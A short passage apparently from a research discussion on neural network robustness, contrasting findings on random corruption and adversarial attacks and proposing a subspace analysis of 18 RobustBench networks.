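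The two trends can both hold, because Fort and colleagues measured resistance to random corruption, while Salvatore and colleagues measured resistance to deliberate attacks, mostly in networks trained to resist them. But together the trends make it hard to treat low dimension as a general requirement for robustness. Applying the subspace method to the 18 networks from RobustBench would show whether their regions become smaller in dimension as the networks become harder to fool, or whether the search from noise just has farther to go.
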